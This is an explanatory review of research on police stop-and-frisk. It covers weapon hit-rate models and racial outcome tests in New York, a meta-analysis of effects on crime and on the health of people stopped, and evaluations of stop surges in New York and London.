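A better way to find the weak stops is to estimate each stop's chance of success separately. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) did this in *Precinct or Prejudice?* for stops in which the officer suspected criminal possession of a weapon. There were 760,502 such stops between 2008 and 2012, about a quarter of all stops. A stop counted as a hit if the officer found any weapon. This measure tests the officer's stated suspicion directly and depends less on the officer's discretion than arrests do.

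They used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a case's features into a probability. The features were things an officer could know before the stop, as recorded on the form afterwards:

- the person's sex, race, build and approximate age, height and weight
- the date, time and precinct, and whether the stop was in public housing, on public transport or elsewhere
- the officer's reasons, such as a suspicious bulge or "furtive movements"
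- whether the officer was in uniform or responding to a radio call, and how long the officer had watched the person
- the hit rate of nearby weapon stops in the previous year

For the last feature, closer stops counted more. A stop one kilometre away had about 61% of the weight of a stop at the same spot, and a stop two kilometres away had about 14%. The model also included every pair of features, so that a suspicious object could matter more in one precinct than in another. This produced 7,705 variables.

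Goel and colleagues fitted the model to 301,513 weapon stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested it on 288,158 from 2011 and 2012. Given a random stop from the test years that found a weapon and another that did not, the model ranked the first higher 83% of the time. Its predicted probabilities also closely matched the actual hit rates.

Officers found a weapon in about 3% of these stops. But the estimated chance of finding one was below 1% in 43% of the stops, and below 0.5% in 19%. The next table ranks the stops from highest to lowest estimated chance. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the published shares and the overall hit rate of 3%.

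| Stops, from most to least promising | Share of all weapons found | Marginal hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 6% | 50% | 1 in 4 |
| Next 4% | 8% | 1 in 17 |
| Next 40% | 29% | 1 in 46 |
| Next 8% | 3% | 1 in 89 |
| Last 42% | 10% | 1 in 140 |

Police could therefore have found half of the weapons with 6% of the stops, or 90% with 58%. They could not have found all of the same weapons with far fewer stops. The remaining 42% of stops, about 121,000 over two years, produced roughly 860 weapons. Whether one weapon per 140 stops justified those stops depends on the break-even hit rate.

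Among stops that found a weapon between 2008 and 2012, officers found a knife in 77% and a gun in only 12%, so Goel and colleagues fitted a separate model for guns. In 95% of the weapon stops, the chance of finding a gun was below 1%. The 12% of stops most likely to find a gun would have found most of the guns, so guns were somewhat harder to predict than weapons in general.

The results also raise a legal question, because US courts have never said what probability amounts to reasonable suspicion. An earlier analysis in *Floyd v. City of New York*, a class action over the stops, judged each stop by the reasons the officer ticked. It treated "furtive movements" as insufficient alone but sufficient when the officer also ticked "high crime area". It classified only 5% of stops as unjustified, although the judge thought the true share was considerably higher. Many more stops look hard to justify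 when judged by the chance of finding a weapon. But even a 1% chance may be well above the chance for a random New Yorker.

The study is weakened by the fact that officers completed the form after the stop. An officer who has just found a knife may be more willing to tick "suspicious object" than one who has found nothing. The model would then appear to predict weapons better than it could if officers had to give their reasons first. Officers may also have noticed things that the form does not cover, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that some stops that look weak on paper may have had better grounds.

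### A score that officers could add up

An officer on the street cannot calculate 7,705 terms, so Goel and colleagues looked for a simpler rule. They fitted a second model that used only the precinct, the type of location and 18 of the reasons on the form, and they did not allow any reason to lower the estimated chance. Thirteen of the 18 reasons then received a weight of zero, including "furtive movements", which officers had ticked in more than half of all stops in 2012. After rounding, three reasons remained:

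| Reason for the stop | Points |
|---|---|
| Suspicious object | 3 |
| Sights and sounds of criminal activity | 1 |
| Suspicious bulge | 1 |

The officer adds up the points and makes the stop only if the total reaches the threshold for that area. If the threshold is 2, for example, a bulge alone is not enough, but a bulge together with signs of a crime is. This rule would have found half the weapons with 8% of the stops, while the full model would have needed 6%.

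The thresholds have to differ by area, because a single citywide threshold performed considerably worse. The rule requires more evidence in many high-crime areas. Officers there had made many stops that found nothing, so the same reason on the form was a weaker sign of a weapon. In some other areas, including much of lower Manhattan, the threshold was zero, so officers would have continued as before.

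The model's training data cover only people whom officers chose to stop, not those who carried a hidden gun past an officer without being stopped. The model therefore cannot estimate the detection rate or identify kinds of people whom police should have stopped but did not. For this reason, Goel and colleagues propose the score only as a second check. An officer first decides in the usual way whether to stop someone, then uses the score to decide whether to go ahead.

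Operators of other kinds of monitors could fill this gap by checking a random sample of unflagged cases. Police generally cannot, because the Fourth Amendment forbids most random searches. The score could also become less accurate once officers used it, since they would have a reason to describe more objects as suspicious. Goel and colleagues expected the model to need regular updates as officers changed their behaviour.

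Court rulings and political opposition had sharply reduced stops by the end of 2013, which gives a rough idea of how well officers could choose whom to stop without the score. In the last four months of that year, officers made 3,985 weapon stops, down from 33,683 in the same months of 2012, and their hit rate rose from 3% to 11%. If they had made the same number of stops but chosen the ones the model ranked highest, the expected hit rate would have been 17%.

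These percentages imply that officers found roughly 440 weapons in those months, down from about 1,000 a year earlier. Even at a 17% hit rate, they would have found fewer than 700. Officers would have found nothing in most of the stops they gave up, but there were so many of these stops that they would still have found several hundred weapons.

### What happened when officers had to explain their stops

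On 5 March 2013, the police department ordered patrol officers to photocopy their notebook entries explaining the reasons for each stop and submit them to their supervisors after every shift. Officers were already supposed to write these entries, but until then they did not have to hand them in. The plaintiffs in the *Floyd* case had asked the court for a similar change only the day before, so officers probably had no time to prepare for it.

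Mummolo, in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, used this sudden change to study the effect of closer supervision. He analysed about 830,000 weapon stops from 2008 to 2015 with an *interrupted time series*, a method that looks for a break in a trend at the moment of a policy change. In simplified form, his model was:

chance of finding a weapon = starting level + jump on 5 March + trend before or after that date

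The jump is the estimated effect of the order. Gradual changes, such as a slow decline in gun carrying, should appear in the trend instead. The estimate would be wrong if something else that affected the hit rate had changed on the same day.

Before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5% of weapon stops. Mummolo estimates that this rate immediately rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on how the model handles the trend. The highest estimate comes from comparing the averages before and after the order, so it includes later changes that the order may not have caused. The models with more flexible trends give an increase of 1 to 3 points, which is still large compared with 3.5%.

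The hit rate rose because officers made fewer stops. Estimates of the immediate drop range from about 30 to 120 weapon stops a day, but the smaller estimates are not statistically significant. The number of stops that found a weapon did not change detectably. This is the best evidence that police could have found about as many weapons with fewer stops, at least for a short time.

The order may still have reduced the number of weapons police found. Goel and colleagues' figures imply that officers were finding roughly eight weapons a day in weapon stops in late 2012, and most of Mummolo's models have too wide a margin of error to rule out a loss of two a day. The number of weapons found fell sharply over the following months and years. The order may have contributed, but so may the city's defeat in the *Floyd* case and the arrival of a new mayor and police commissioner. Mummolo found no sudden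 increase in homicides or robberies after the order, though this does not rule out a smaller or slower effect on crime.

Officers could have produced the same jump in the recorded hit rate by hiding unsuccessful stops. They might have listed unsuccessful weapon stops under another crime, but recorded stops for other suspected crimes also fell, and the rate at which those stops found weapons barely changed. Officers might instead have left unsuccessful stops unrecorded. Mummolo considers this less likely for officers in uniform, because people can identify them and complain, and the jump was nearly the same among uniformed officers alone.

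Cutting the number of stops does not by itself raise the hit rate. Weapon stops had already fallen steeply during 2012 while the hit rate stayed about the same, which suggests that officers were giving up strong and weak stops in similar proportions. The order seems to have made them more selective. Several of the six officers Mummolo interviewed said they avoided doubtful stops because they expected supervisors to look for mistakes. Their accounts fit the figures, though six people cannot represent a force of more than 30,000.

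### Can hit rates reveal racial bias?

Researchers also use hit rates to test whether police treat racial groups differently, a method called an *outcome test*. If officers stop members of one group on weaker evidence, a larger share of those stops should find nothing. A lower hit rate for that group may therefore be a sign that officers apply a lower threshold to it.

In the weapon stops of 2011 and 2012, Goel and colleagues found hit rates of 2.5% for Black people, 3.6% for Hispanic people and 11% for white people. The gap is much smaller when a hit means an arrest and all stops are counted. Jones-Brown and colleagues report that 5.8% of stops of Black people in 2012 ended in an arrest, compared with 6.7% for white people. But arrests are a poor measure here. If officers are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, that bias raises the hit rate for Black people and hides how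 weak the grounds for stopping them were.

Even with a good definition, average hit rates can mislead. The following invented example has two groups and two police forces. Each person the police consider stopping has a 1%, 4% or 10% chance of carrying a weapon, and the officers know which.

| | Lowest chance that leads to a stop | People stopped | Weapons found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force 1, group A | 1% | 800 at 1%, 200 at 10% | 28 | 2.8% |
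| Force 1, group B | 1% | 200 at 1%, 800 at 10% | 82 | 8.2% |
| Force 2, group A | 1% | 400 at 1%, 600 at 10% | 64 | 6.4% |
| Force 2, group B | 4% | 600 at 4%, 400 at 10% | 64 | 6.4% |

Force 1 applies the same threshold to everyone, but its hit rate for group A is about a third of its rate for group B, only because group B includes more people who are well above the threshold. Force 2 discriminates by stopping members of group A who have a 1% chance of carrying a weapon but not similar members of group B, yet its hit rates for the two groups are identical. An outcome test would therefore wrongly indicate that Force 1 discriminates and Force 2 does not.

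This is called the *infra-marginality problem*. Detecting different thresholds requires the hit rate at the margin, among the least suspicious people officers stop in each group. The average hit rate also includes everyone above the margin, where the groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the officers' standards.

Much of the racial gap in hit rates came from where the stops took place. Police made most weapon stops in high-crime areas where most residents were Black or Hispanic, and they stopped people there on weaker grounds. Across the city, the hit rate for white people was 4.5 times the rate for Black people, but within the same precinct and type of location, it was about twice as high on average.

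Goel and colleagues then used their model to estimate that the hit rate for stops of Black people would have been 3.8%, rather than the actual 2.5%, if those people had been white but otherwise the same on the form. They concluded that officers had stopped Black people on less evidence than white people in similar situations. Their analysis cannot show whether officers knowingly applied a lower standard or wrongly believed that Black people were more likely to be armed.

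This comparison is much more convincing than the citywide averages because it removes many of the differences between the groups. It does not fully solve the infra-marginality problem. Two people whose stop forms are identical may still have looked different to the officer, and the model compares average hit rates among people with the same recorded features, not hit rates among those who were only just suspicious enough to be stopped.

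In some cases, the location of a stop affected the chance of finding a weapon more than race did. Officers found weapons on about 1% of the Black people they stopped in public housing on suspicion of carrying one. The model predicts a rate of 1.3% if the same people had been white, and 2% if they had been Black but stopped on the street in the same precinct. The policy of stopping people on weaker grounds in public housing would therefore have mainly affected Black and Hispanic residents even if every officer had ignored race.

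Dropping the stops least likely to find a weapon would have reduced the racial imbalance. Black people made up 61% of people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon in 2011 and 2012, but only 44% of people in the tenth of those stops most likely to find one. The 2013 order did not clearly have the same effect. Mummolo found no evidence that it closed the racial gap in hit rates, and some signs that hit rates improved more in neighbourhoods with a larger share of white residents.

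## Do more police stops reduce crime, and what do they cost those stopped?

The number of guns that New York police found cannot show whether their stops discouraged people from carrying guns. Researchers have compared crime in areas with more and fewer stops, and have surveyed people about their health, opinions and behaviour after the police stopped them. Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues (2023) reviewed both kinds of study in *Police stops to reduce crime*, written for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social policy.

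### How an empty stop could prevent crime

A person whom police have stopped may decide that carrying a weapon is too risky, an effect called *specific deterrence*. People who only hear about the stops may decide the same, which is called *general deterrence*. But officers making stops are also visible, and offenders may avoid a street with police on it whether or not the police stop anyone. In that case, a city could get the same reduction in crime by having officers walk the same streets without searching pedestrians.

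Stops could also increase crime. According to labelling theory, a teenager whom police treat as an offender may come to see himself as one and spend more time with people who break the law.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Police make more stops where there is more crime, so a map of New York would show the most stops in the most dangerous neighbourhoods even if stops worked well. Following one neighbourhood over time can make stops look more effective than they are, because commanders often send extra officers after a few unusually bad months, when crime would probably have fallen back towards its normal level anyway. Stops also add to recorded crime, because an officer who finds a knife records a weapons offence that nobody would otherwise have reported.

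Many studies try to avoid these errors with *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in crime in an area with extra stops to the change over the same period in a control area. Suppose crime falls from 200 to 157 offences a month in the first area and from 100 to 90 in the control area (these numbers are invented). The relative rate of crime is then

(157 ÷ 200) ÷ (90 ÷ 100) = 0.87

Crime in the first area is 13% lower than it would have been had it followed the control area's trend. This is a good estimate of the effect of the stops only if crime would otherwise have changed by the same proportion in both areas.

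### What the Campbell review found about crime

The review covers 40 studies published between 1970 and 2021. Eleven compare areas and 29 compare individuals. Thirty-three come from the United States and most of the others from the United Kingdom. Only one study assigned treatment at random. Ten used control groups chosen or statistically matched to resemble the treated group, and 29 used unmatched groups.

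Petersen and colleagues combined nine of the area studies and found that crime was 13% lower in treated areas than in control areas (95% confidence interval 9% to 16%). Every study's estimate was a reduction, and the estimates varied little more than would be expected by chance. The control areas generally received ordinary policing, which could include some stops, so most of the studies compare more stops with fewer. An early study in San Diego instead suspended stops in one police beat and continued them in another.

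The reviewers rated one of the nine studies at low risk of bias and one at high risk, and had some concerns about the other seven. Weak designs do not seem to have inflated the average. Studies that looked for similar control areas found a 19% reduction and the others found 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. American studies found a 14% reduction. European studies found a 5% reduction, with an interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase.

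The one randomised study was the Philadelphia Foot Patrol Experiment, which covered 120 small beats. Officers on foot increased pedestrian stops by 64% and violent crime fell by 23%, according to *Apples, Oranges and Aircraft Carriers* (Ratcliffe, 2023), a comment by the criminologist who led the experiment. But only the locations of the patrols were randomised, and officers had considerable freedom in how they policed them, so the experiment tested foot patrol as a whole. Several other programmes in the review also added officers. Pittsburgh sent an extra patrol team to two high-crime zones two nights a week, and Kansas City paid officers overtime to look for guns. The 13% therefore reflects combinations of stops and patrols, and dividing it by the number of stops would not show the effect of one stop.

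The review also excluded some less favourable evidence. Petersen and colleagues required a treated group and a control group, which ruled out studies that relate crime to the number of stops, including work by Rosenfeld and Fornango. In *The Impact of Police Stops on Precinct Robbery and Burglary Rates* (2014), Rosenfeld and Fornango found few effects on robbery or burglary in New York between 2003 and 2010. In a later analysis of smaller neighbourhoods, *The Relationship between Crime and Stop, Question, and Frisk Rates*, they found small reductions in crime but concluded that the way the city ran its policy ruled out strong causal claims.

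A reduction in crime in the treated area is worth little if stops only push crime into neighbouring areas. Across the four studies that checked, crime in neighbouring areas also fell, by 7% on average (interval 4% to 9%). But this average depends heavily on one large New York study. The other three all pointed towards displacement, and Petersen and colleagues advise caution.

Official guidance in both countries relies on this review and so adds no independent evidence. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, rates pedestrian stops "Promising" for reducing crime. In Britain, Nair, White and colleagues (2024) found no other review that met their criteria for *Police stops to reduce crime*, a technical report for the Youth Endowment Fund.

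### Stops and crime on single streets

Weisburd, Wooditch and colleagues (2016), in *Do Stop, Question, and Frisk Practices Deter Crime?*, studied New York between 2006 and 2011 by street segment, usually one block between two intersections. Police concentrated their stops on a small number of high-crime streets, so data for a whole precinct could hide an effect on those streets. According to CrimeSolutions, the average segment had 0.08 crimes and 0.29 stops a week, while the worst 1% of segments had 1.7 crimes a week each and a quarter of all crime on the city's streets.

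Because officers go where crime is rising, the study used a *Bartik instrument*, which predicts the number of stops in each place from its usual share of stops and the change in stops over a wider area. A sudden burst of crime on one street does not affect this number, so researchers can use the prediction in place of the actual count. The method fails if the wider change affects local crime other than through the stops themselves, for example because more officers arrive along with more stops.

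In the Bronx and Brooklyn, each additional stop on a street segment reduced the chance of a crime there in the following week by 2 percentage points. The estimated reduction was 7.3 points in Staten Island, and the effect was not statistically significant in Manhattan or Queens. The effect per stop must eventually shrink as stops increase. At 2 points per stop, a fifth extra stop would push the predicted chance below zero on a street where the weekly chance of a crime was 8% or less.

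In the Bronx, the only borough where the study examined timing and distance, stops reduced crime only over short distances and for less than five days. There was little sign that crime moved elsewhere. If this is right, police would have to keep making stops on the same streets to keep crime down.

The Campbell review lists the study as finding a 16% reduction in crime, but the University of Pennsylvania's *Does Stop-And-Frisk Reduce Crime?* puts the effect at around 2%. These figures measure different things. The 16% compares weeks in which a street had a stop with weeks in which it had none. Streets averaged 0.29 stops a week, so at least 71% of these street-weeks had no stop. A city deciding whether to adopt such a policy needs to know the overall reduction in crime, which can be much smaller than the reduction in the places and weeks where police are most active. The review's 13% may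 also be larger than the overall reduction.

### Operation Impact

In January 2003, the New York police sent about 1,500 new officers, roughly two-thirds of that year's academy graduates, to 24 high-crime areas called impact zones. Their commanders encouraged them to make stops and enforce laws against minor offences. The programme, Operation Impact, later spread to almost every precinct. MacDonald, Fagan and Geller (*The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests*, 2016) studied the programme using monthly crime counts from 2004 to 2012 for 8,091 census block groups, each a cluster of several city blocks.

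They compared impact zones with other parts of the same precinct in the same month. In simplified form, their main model was:

log of expected crimes = b × (1 in an impact zone, 0 elsewhere) + level for that precinct and month

The estimate of b for all crime was −0.124. Since e^−0.124 is 0.88, an impact zone had 12% fewer reported crimes than the model would otherwise predict. Burglary fell by 46% and robbery by about 15%. Reported weapons offences rose by 37%, mainly because officers found more knives. Crime in adjacent areas fell by 7%, but robbery there rose by about 5%, so some robbers may have moved a few blocks away.

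Police chose the zones because of their high crime, and part of the later fall may have been a return to normal. When MacDonald and colleagues allowed for crime in the two months before a zone began, the reduction shrank to 10%. When they instead gave each block group its own baseline and each precinct a smooth trend over time, the effects became much smaller. The fall in total crime was no longer statistically significant, although robbery, burglary and assault still fell. They prefer the main model because the alternative treats block groups as independent, even though several in the same precinct became zones together. But the main model has no separate baseline for each block group, which is a serious weakness when police choose the areas. The reductions in robbery and burglary are therefore more convincing than the 12% reduction in total crime.

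MacDonald and colleagues then classified the stops by the reasons officers had ticked on the form. They counted a stop as based on *probable cause* if the officer reported actions suggesting a drug deal or a violent crime, or saw the person "casing" a victim or a location. They counted it as based on *general suspicion* if the officer ticked only reasons such as furtive movements, evasive actions, a suspicious bulge or a match with a description. General-suspicion stops were 50% more common in the zones and increased the most under the programme.

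Only the probable-cause stops went with a consistent fall in crime. A block group in an impact zone had 5.05 reported crimes in an average month, and the model predicts the following number after a given number of additional probable-cause stops:

5.05 × e^(−0.01 × stops)

One hundred stops in a month would lower the number of crimes from 5.05 to 1.86. But the average block group in a zone had only 4.15 of these stops a month, which prevented about 0.2 crimes by the same formula. Officers would have needed to make about five times as many stops to prevent one crime a month. MacDonald and colleagues describe the effect as statistically significant but of little practical importance.

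More general-suspicion stops were not associated with less crime overall, but they were associated with slightly fewer assaults and slightly more burglaries and minor offences. This fits the earlier evidence on hit rates, where "furtive movements" did not predict whether a stop would find a weapon. However, the group includes stops for a suspicious bulge, which was one of the few useful signs of a weapon in Goel and colleagues' analysis, so an average of zero across all these stops does not rule out that some of them were useful.

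The difference between the two kinds of stop may not be causal either. Officers decided when to make a stop, and those who saw crimes in progress may have been more experienced or more attentive on patrol. Their presence could have deterred offenders even if they had stopped no one.

### Stops or extra officers?

According to the University of Pennsylvania summary, the extra police in Operation Impact helped reduce crime in the zones, but most of the stops did not play a meaningful role. The summary also notes that Weisburd, Wooditch and colleagues did not separate the effect of stops from that of added officers.

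Two older studies suggest that stops have an effect beyond that of visible patrols. In Kansas City and Indianapolis, officers used stops to search for illegal weapons. Petersen and colleagues report that gun and violent crime fell but other kinds of crime did not. If offenders had simply been avoiding visible patrols, burglary and theft should have fallen too.

By contrast, a later British study found no significant change in violent or weapons crime after Northumbria Police greatly increased stop and search on streets near the scene of a 2019 murder. Antisocial behaviour and criminal damage declined, which the researcher attributed to police presence. Tebes and Fagan (2022), in a preliminary draft, likewise found that serious crime did not rise more in the New York neighbourhoods that lost the most stops after 2012 than it did elsewhere.

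A convincing test would send the same number of officers to similar streets and allow proactive stops on only half of those streets, chosen at random. The San Diego study came close, but it covered only three police beats and did not assign them at random. Until someone runs a larger, randomized study, the 13% reduction is better evidence for targeted policing that includes stops than for stops themselves.

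### How people fare after a stop

Most studies in the Campbell review compare people whom police have stopped with people whom they have not. The table shows the combined results.

| Outcome among people stopped | Samples | People | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health problems | 8 | 71,810 | odds ratio 1.46 | 1.24 to 1.72 |
| Physical health problems | 4 | 64,898 | odds ratio 1.36 | 1.14 to 1.62 |
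| Favourable attitudes to police | 9 | 41,423 | g = −0.38 | −0.59 to −0.17 |
| Self-reported offending | 4 | 11,402 | g = 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.48 |

An *odds ratio* of 1.46 means that the odds of a mental health problem are 46% higher, not that 46% more people have one. If 20% of people who were never stopped have a problem, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.46 gives odds of 0.365 for people who were stopped, or about 27% of them. The mental health studies covered symptoms of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress, and suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The physical health studies covered poor sleep and poor general health.

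The other two outcomes use *Hedges' g*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.30 means that the average person who has been stopped reports more offending than about 62% of those who have not. Petersen and colleagues also express this as a gap of 15%, as if 57.5% of stopped people and 42.5% of the others scored above the midpoint for offending. This does not mean that stopped people commit 15% more crimes.

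Police stops may harm young people more than adults. Being stopped was associated with 74% higher odds of a mental health problem in the two youth samples and 32% higher odds in the six adult samples, though the difference between the age groups fell just short of statistical significance. There was no such difference in attitudes to the police. Too few studies reported results by race for the review to compare racial groups, and no eligible study measured violence during stops.

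The neighbours of people who were stopped did not seem to share their resentment. In Kansas City, residents of the treated area became less afraid of crime and more satisfied with their neighbourhood than those in the control area. Indianapolis residents continued to support the police. In San Diego, fear of crime increased where police suspended stops. But neighbourhood-wide surveys can miss harm to a minority, because most respondents have never been stopped.

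### Are the harms causal?

All of these comparisons could exaggerate the harm. A depressed teenager may spend more time on the street at night and so meet the police more often, in which case depression leads to the stop. Someone who already dislikes the police may behave in a way that attracts their attention. Many of the surveys asked about stops and health in the same interview, so nobody can tell which came first. The reviewers rated 26 individual studies, 16 of them at high risk of bias and two at low risk.

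Both low-risk studies concern offending. They followed young people in seven American cities and used a first survey to match those the police later stopped with similar young people who were not stopped. Those who were stopped reported more offending in the six months after the period in which the stop took place, so the offending measured came after the stop. But surveys cannot record everything that attracts police attention, such as which corner someone stands on and with whom.

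The combined estimate for offending is also fragile. When Petersen and colleagues included every available result from the four samples, the estimate fell only from 0.30 to 0.26, but its interval widened to −0.02 to 0.54, which includes zero. That method is unreliable with only four samples, so the check neither confirms nor overturns the main result.

A few studies controlled for people's mental health in an earlier survey and still found worse mental health among those stopped. Years could pass between surveys, however, so a person's health may have declined before the stop. Studies with matched groups found 43% higher odds of poor mental health among people stopped, close to the 49% in unmatched studies. This suggests that obvious differences such as age, sex and race do not explain the whole gap. It is reasonable to believe that stops harm some people, but the size of the average harm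 is much less certain than the confidence intervals suggest.

What counted as a "stop" also varied. A survey in 26 European countries asked whether police had approached people, stopped them or made contact for any reason in the past two years. One American survey asked teenagers whether police had ever stopped them on the street, at school, in a car or elsewhere. Neither question is specific to a policy like New York's or shows how much harm one more stop does to someone police have already stopped five times.

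If stops do increase offending among the people stopped, specific deterrence cannot explain the fall in crime. Other people would have to be offending less, because of general deterrence or police presence, and by enough to outweigh the additional offending. Most of the area studies lasted a year or less and measured crime while the programme was still running, so they would miss offending that developed later.

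### Could police get the same reduction with less harm?

*Hot spots policing* concentrates officers on the small areas with the most crime. *Problem-oriented policing* tries to change the conditions behind a recurring problem. Officers usually identify the problem, analyse its causes, design a response and assess the results (Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues, 2020, *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder*). Petersen and colleagues report that separate reviews found that hot spots policing reduced crime by 16% and problem-oriented policing by 33.8%. These figures are supported by more and better studies than those on police stops, and the studies generally did not find the harm to individuals found for stops.

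Weisburd, Petersen and Fay conclude in *Does Scientific Evidence Support the Widespread Use of SQFs* (2023) that the evidence does not support widespread use of stop, question and frisk (SQF). In *The evidence shows that stop and frisk should not be implemented* (2024), they say that places with serious gun violence might be an exception, but that more research is needed to establish this.

The 16% reduction in crime from hot spots policing is at the top of the 9% to 16% interval for stops, so the two may work equally well. They are also hard to compare because hot spots officers often make stops. The review *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* includes the study of Operation Impact, so part of the evidence for hot spots policing comes from a programme that made heavy use of stops.

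Hot spots policing can cause resentment too. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* reports a randomised trial in three cities, in which some officers learned to treat people more fairly and respectfully before working at hot spots. They made over 60% fewer arrests than officers without the training. Residents were more likely to think that police harassed people and used too much force if the officers at their hot spot had not been trained this way. How officers behave seems to matter as well as how many people they stop, although the trial did not test whether training reduces the harm of a stop.

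The case for the alternatives is strongest if police presence produces most of the benefit. Officers could then patrol the same streets, stop only people they see doing something specific, and prevent nearly as much crime. If searches, rather than presence, discourage people from carrying guns, patrols without searches would be a poorer substitute.

### Ratcliffe's objection

Ratcliffe agrees that the evidence does not support widespread use of stops, but he disputes the claim by Weisburd, Petersen and Fay that harm to the people stopped probably offsets the reduction in crime. Economists have estimated the cost of many crimes, but nobody has done the same for the damage stops do to people's health or their trust in the police. Ratcliffe argues that without a common measure, nobody can say whether the 23% fall in violent crime in Philadelphia was worth the harm to those stopped. He adds that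 surveys rarely include victims of violent crime and cannot include those who were murdered. He also worries that campaigners will use the review to oppose all investigative stops, and that people would have less reason to leave their weapons at home if the stops ended.

Weisburd, Petersen and Fay accepted that the decision must be a matter of judgement and may differ between communities, so it is hard for them to maintain that the harms probably offset the gains. Measuring crime and health on the same scale would not prove it either, because the two estimates come from separate sets of studies. The crime studies measure a programme's effects on an area, while the health studies describe people who may have met the police under quite different policies.

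Part of the question can still be answered without putting a value on the harms. In MacDonald and colleagues' model, 100 probable-cause stops prevent about three crimes, so these stops are worthwhile if preventing one reported crime justifies the harm done by about 31 stops. Across the city, around two in five reported crimes were misdemeanours and one in five was a violent felony, so reasonable people could disagree about whether it does. In the same model, general-suspicion stops produce no overall reduction in crime. If that is correct, they are not worthwhile however highly one values preventing a crime, and Ratcliffe's objection does not change that.

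## What happened to crime when police stops rose or fell sharply?

Police usually make more stops when crime rises, which makes it hard to measure how stops affect crime. A sudden change of policy partly avoids this problem. When a force triples its searches or cuts them by two-thirds, the change is usually too large to be a response to last month's crime, so researchers can look at what happened to crime afterwards. But other things often change at the same time. A surge usually brings extra officers, and a cut may follow a scandal that also lowers police morale and makes people less willing to report crimes.

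### London's surge in weapons searches

In London, the number of 10- to 19-year-olds killed with knives rose from six in 2003–04 to 19 in 2007–08. The Metropolitan Police responded in May 2008 with Operation BLUNT 2. The force used intelligence about knife crime to sort the city's 32 boroughs into three tiers, and concentrated extra officers in tier 1. McCandless, Feist and colleagues (2016) evaluated the operation for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, in *Do initiatives involving substantial increases in stop and search reduce crime?*

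| Tier | Boroughs | Weapons searches, year before | Weapons searches, first year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 34,154 | 123,335 | 261% |
| 2 | 6 | 14,235 | 42,277 | 197% |
| 3 | 16 | 21,989 | 40,092 | 82% |

Most of the added searches were under Section 60, which lets officers search people without suspecting anyone in particular, in an area where they expect violence. Section 60 searches in tier 1 increased ninefold. Across London, the share of Section 60 searches that ended in an arrest fell from 4% to 2%.

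McCandless and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare the two years before the operation with its first two years. They treated tiers 1 and 2 as the surge group and tier 3 as the control group, and controlled for borough, month, population and unemployment. The table shows how far crime in the surge group departed from the level expected from the control group's trend.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
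|---|---|---|
| Knife robberies | +2.9% | −7.7% to +14.8% |
| Knife assaults | +0.6% | −8.4% to +10.5% |
| All robberies | −1.5% | −10.5% to +8.4% |
| Ambulance calls for knife injuries | +16.4% | +3.3% to +31.2% |
| Ambulance calls for all weapon injuries | +10.9% | +0.5% to +22.3% |

None of the police measures fell significantly. The result was similar when McCandless and colleagues looked only at the first year, in which searches peaked, and when they regrouped the boroughs by how much searches had actually increased. Knife homicides were too rare for this analysis, but they fell in both tier 1 and tier 3. The searches therefore probably did not cause the fall in tier 1, though the researchers could not rule that out.

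The ambulance figures are valuable because they do not depend on what victims report or what police record. They are also the only significant results in the table, but calls fell less where searches increased more, the opposite of what we would expect if searches reduced stabbings. McCandless and colleagues suggest that something else reduced knife injuries in tier 3, where these injuries had been rising faster before the operation, and do not conclude that searches caused stabbings. If they are right, the trends in the two groups already differed, and the comparison could also hide a benefit of the searches.

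### How large an effect could the study have missed?

McCandless and colleagues found no reduction in crime, but their intervals include both decreases and increases. The tier 1 boroughs recorded about 2,710 knife assaults and 17,000 robberies in the year before the operation. At the favourable end of the intervals, the operation would have prevented about 230 knife assaults or 1,800 robberies a year. The police added about 89,000 searches in tier 1, so that would be one fewer knife assault for every 390 extra searches, or one fewer robbery for every 50, which some people would consider worthwhile.

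Small effects are harder to see in areas as large as the boroughs, which average over 200,000 residents. Suppose searches cut knife crime by 13%, the average reduction in the Campbell review, but only on streets that account for a quarter of a borough's knife crime. The borough's total would fall by about 3%, well within the intervals for the police measures.

Such local effects may also be brief. McCandless and colleagues describe an unpublished thesis by O'Brien on 14 hot spots during the operation. In most of them, recorded crime fell on days with five or more searches but returned to about its earlier level within three days. O'Brien could not tell whether the searches or the visible presence of officers caused the drop.

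The comparison would also miss deterrence that spread across London. If publicity about the operation had reduced knife crime by 10% in every borough, both groups would have improved equally and the estimated effect would be zero. Searches in tier 3 also rose by 82%, so the study compares a very large increase with a smaller one. It gives good reason to doubt that the additional surge greatly reduced crime across whole boroughs, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if police ended searches altogether.

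On the other hand, BLUNT 2 also included metal-detecting arches, sweeps for hidden weapons and after-school patrols. If these measures had any effect, they probably reduced crime, so they are more likely to have inflated the estimated benefit of the searches than to have lowered it.

### Extra searches per crime prevented

Tiratelli, Quinton and Bradford (2018), in *Does Stop and Search Deter Crime?*, analysed searches and crime in 31 London boroughs from 2004 to 2014. They tested whether a borough with more searches in one week or month had less crime in the next, after allowing for its earlier crime, long-term trend and police numbers, and for anything that affected the whole city at once. They counted only crimes that a search could plausibly detect or prevent, such as violence, theft and drug offences.

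A 10% increase in searches went with 0.32% less crime the following month. The p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 0.08% to 0.56%. The weekly version of the model gave a reduction of 0.14%. Tiratelli and colleagues called these effects extremely small, but a percentage can be misleading here because there were more crimes than searches. The average borough had 229 searches and 409 relevant crimes a week, so the monthly result converts as follows:

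- 10% more searches = about 23 extra searches a week
- 0.32% less crime = about 1.3 fewer crimes a week
- 23 ÷ 1.3 = about 18 extra searches per crime prevented

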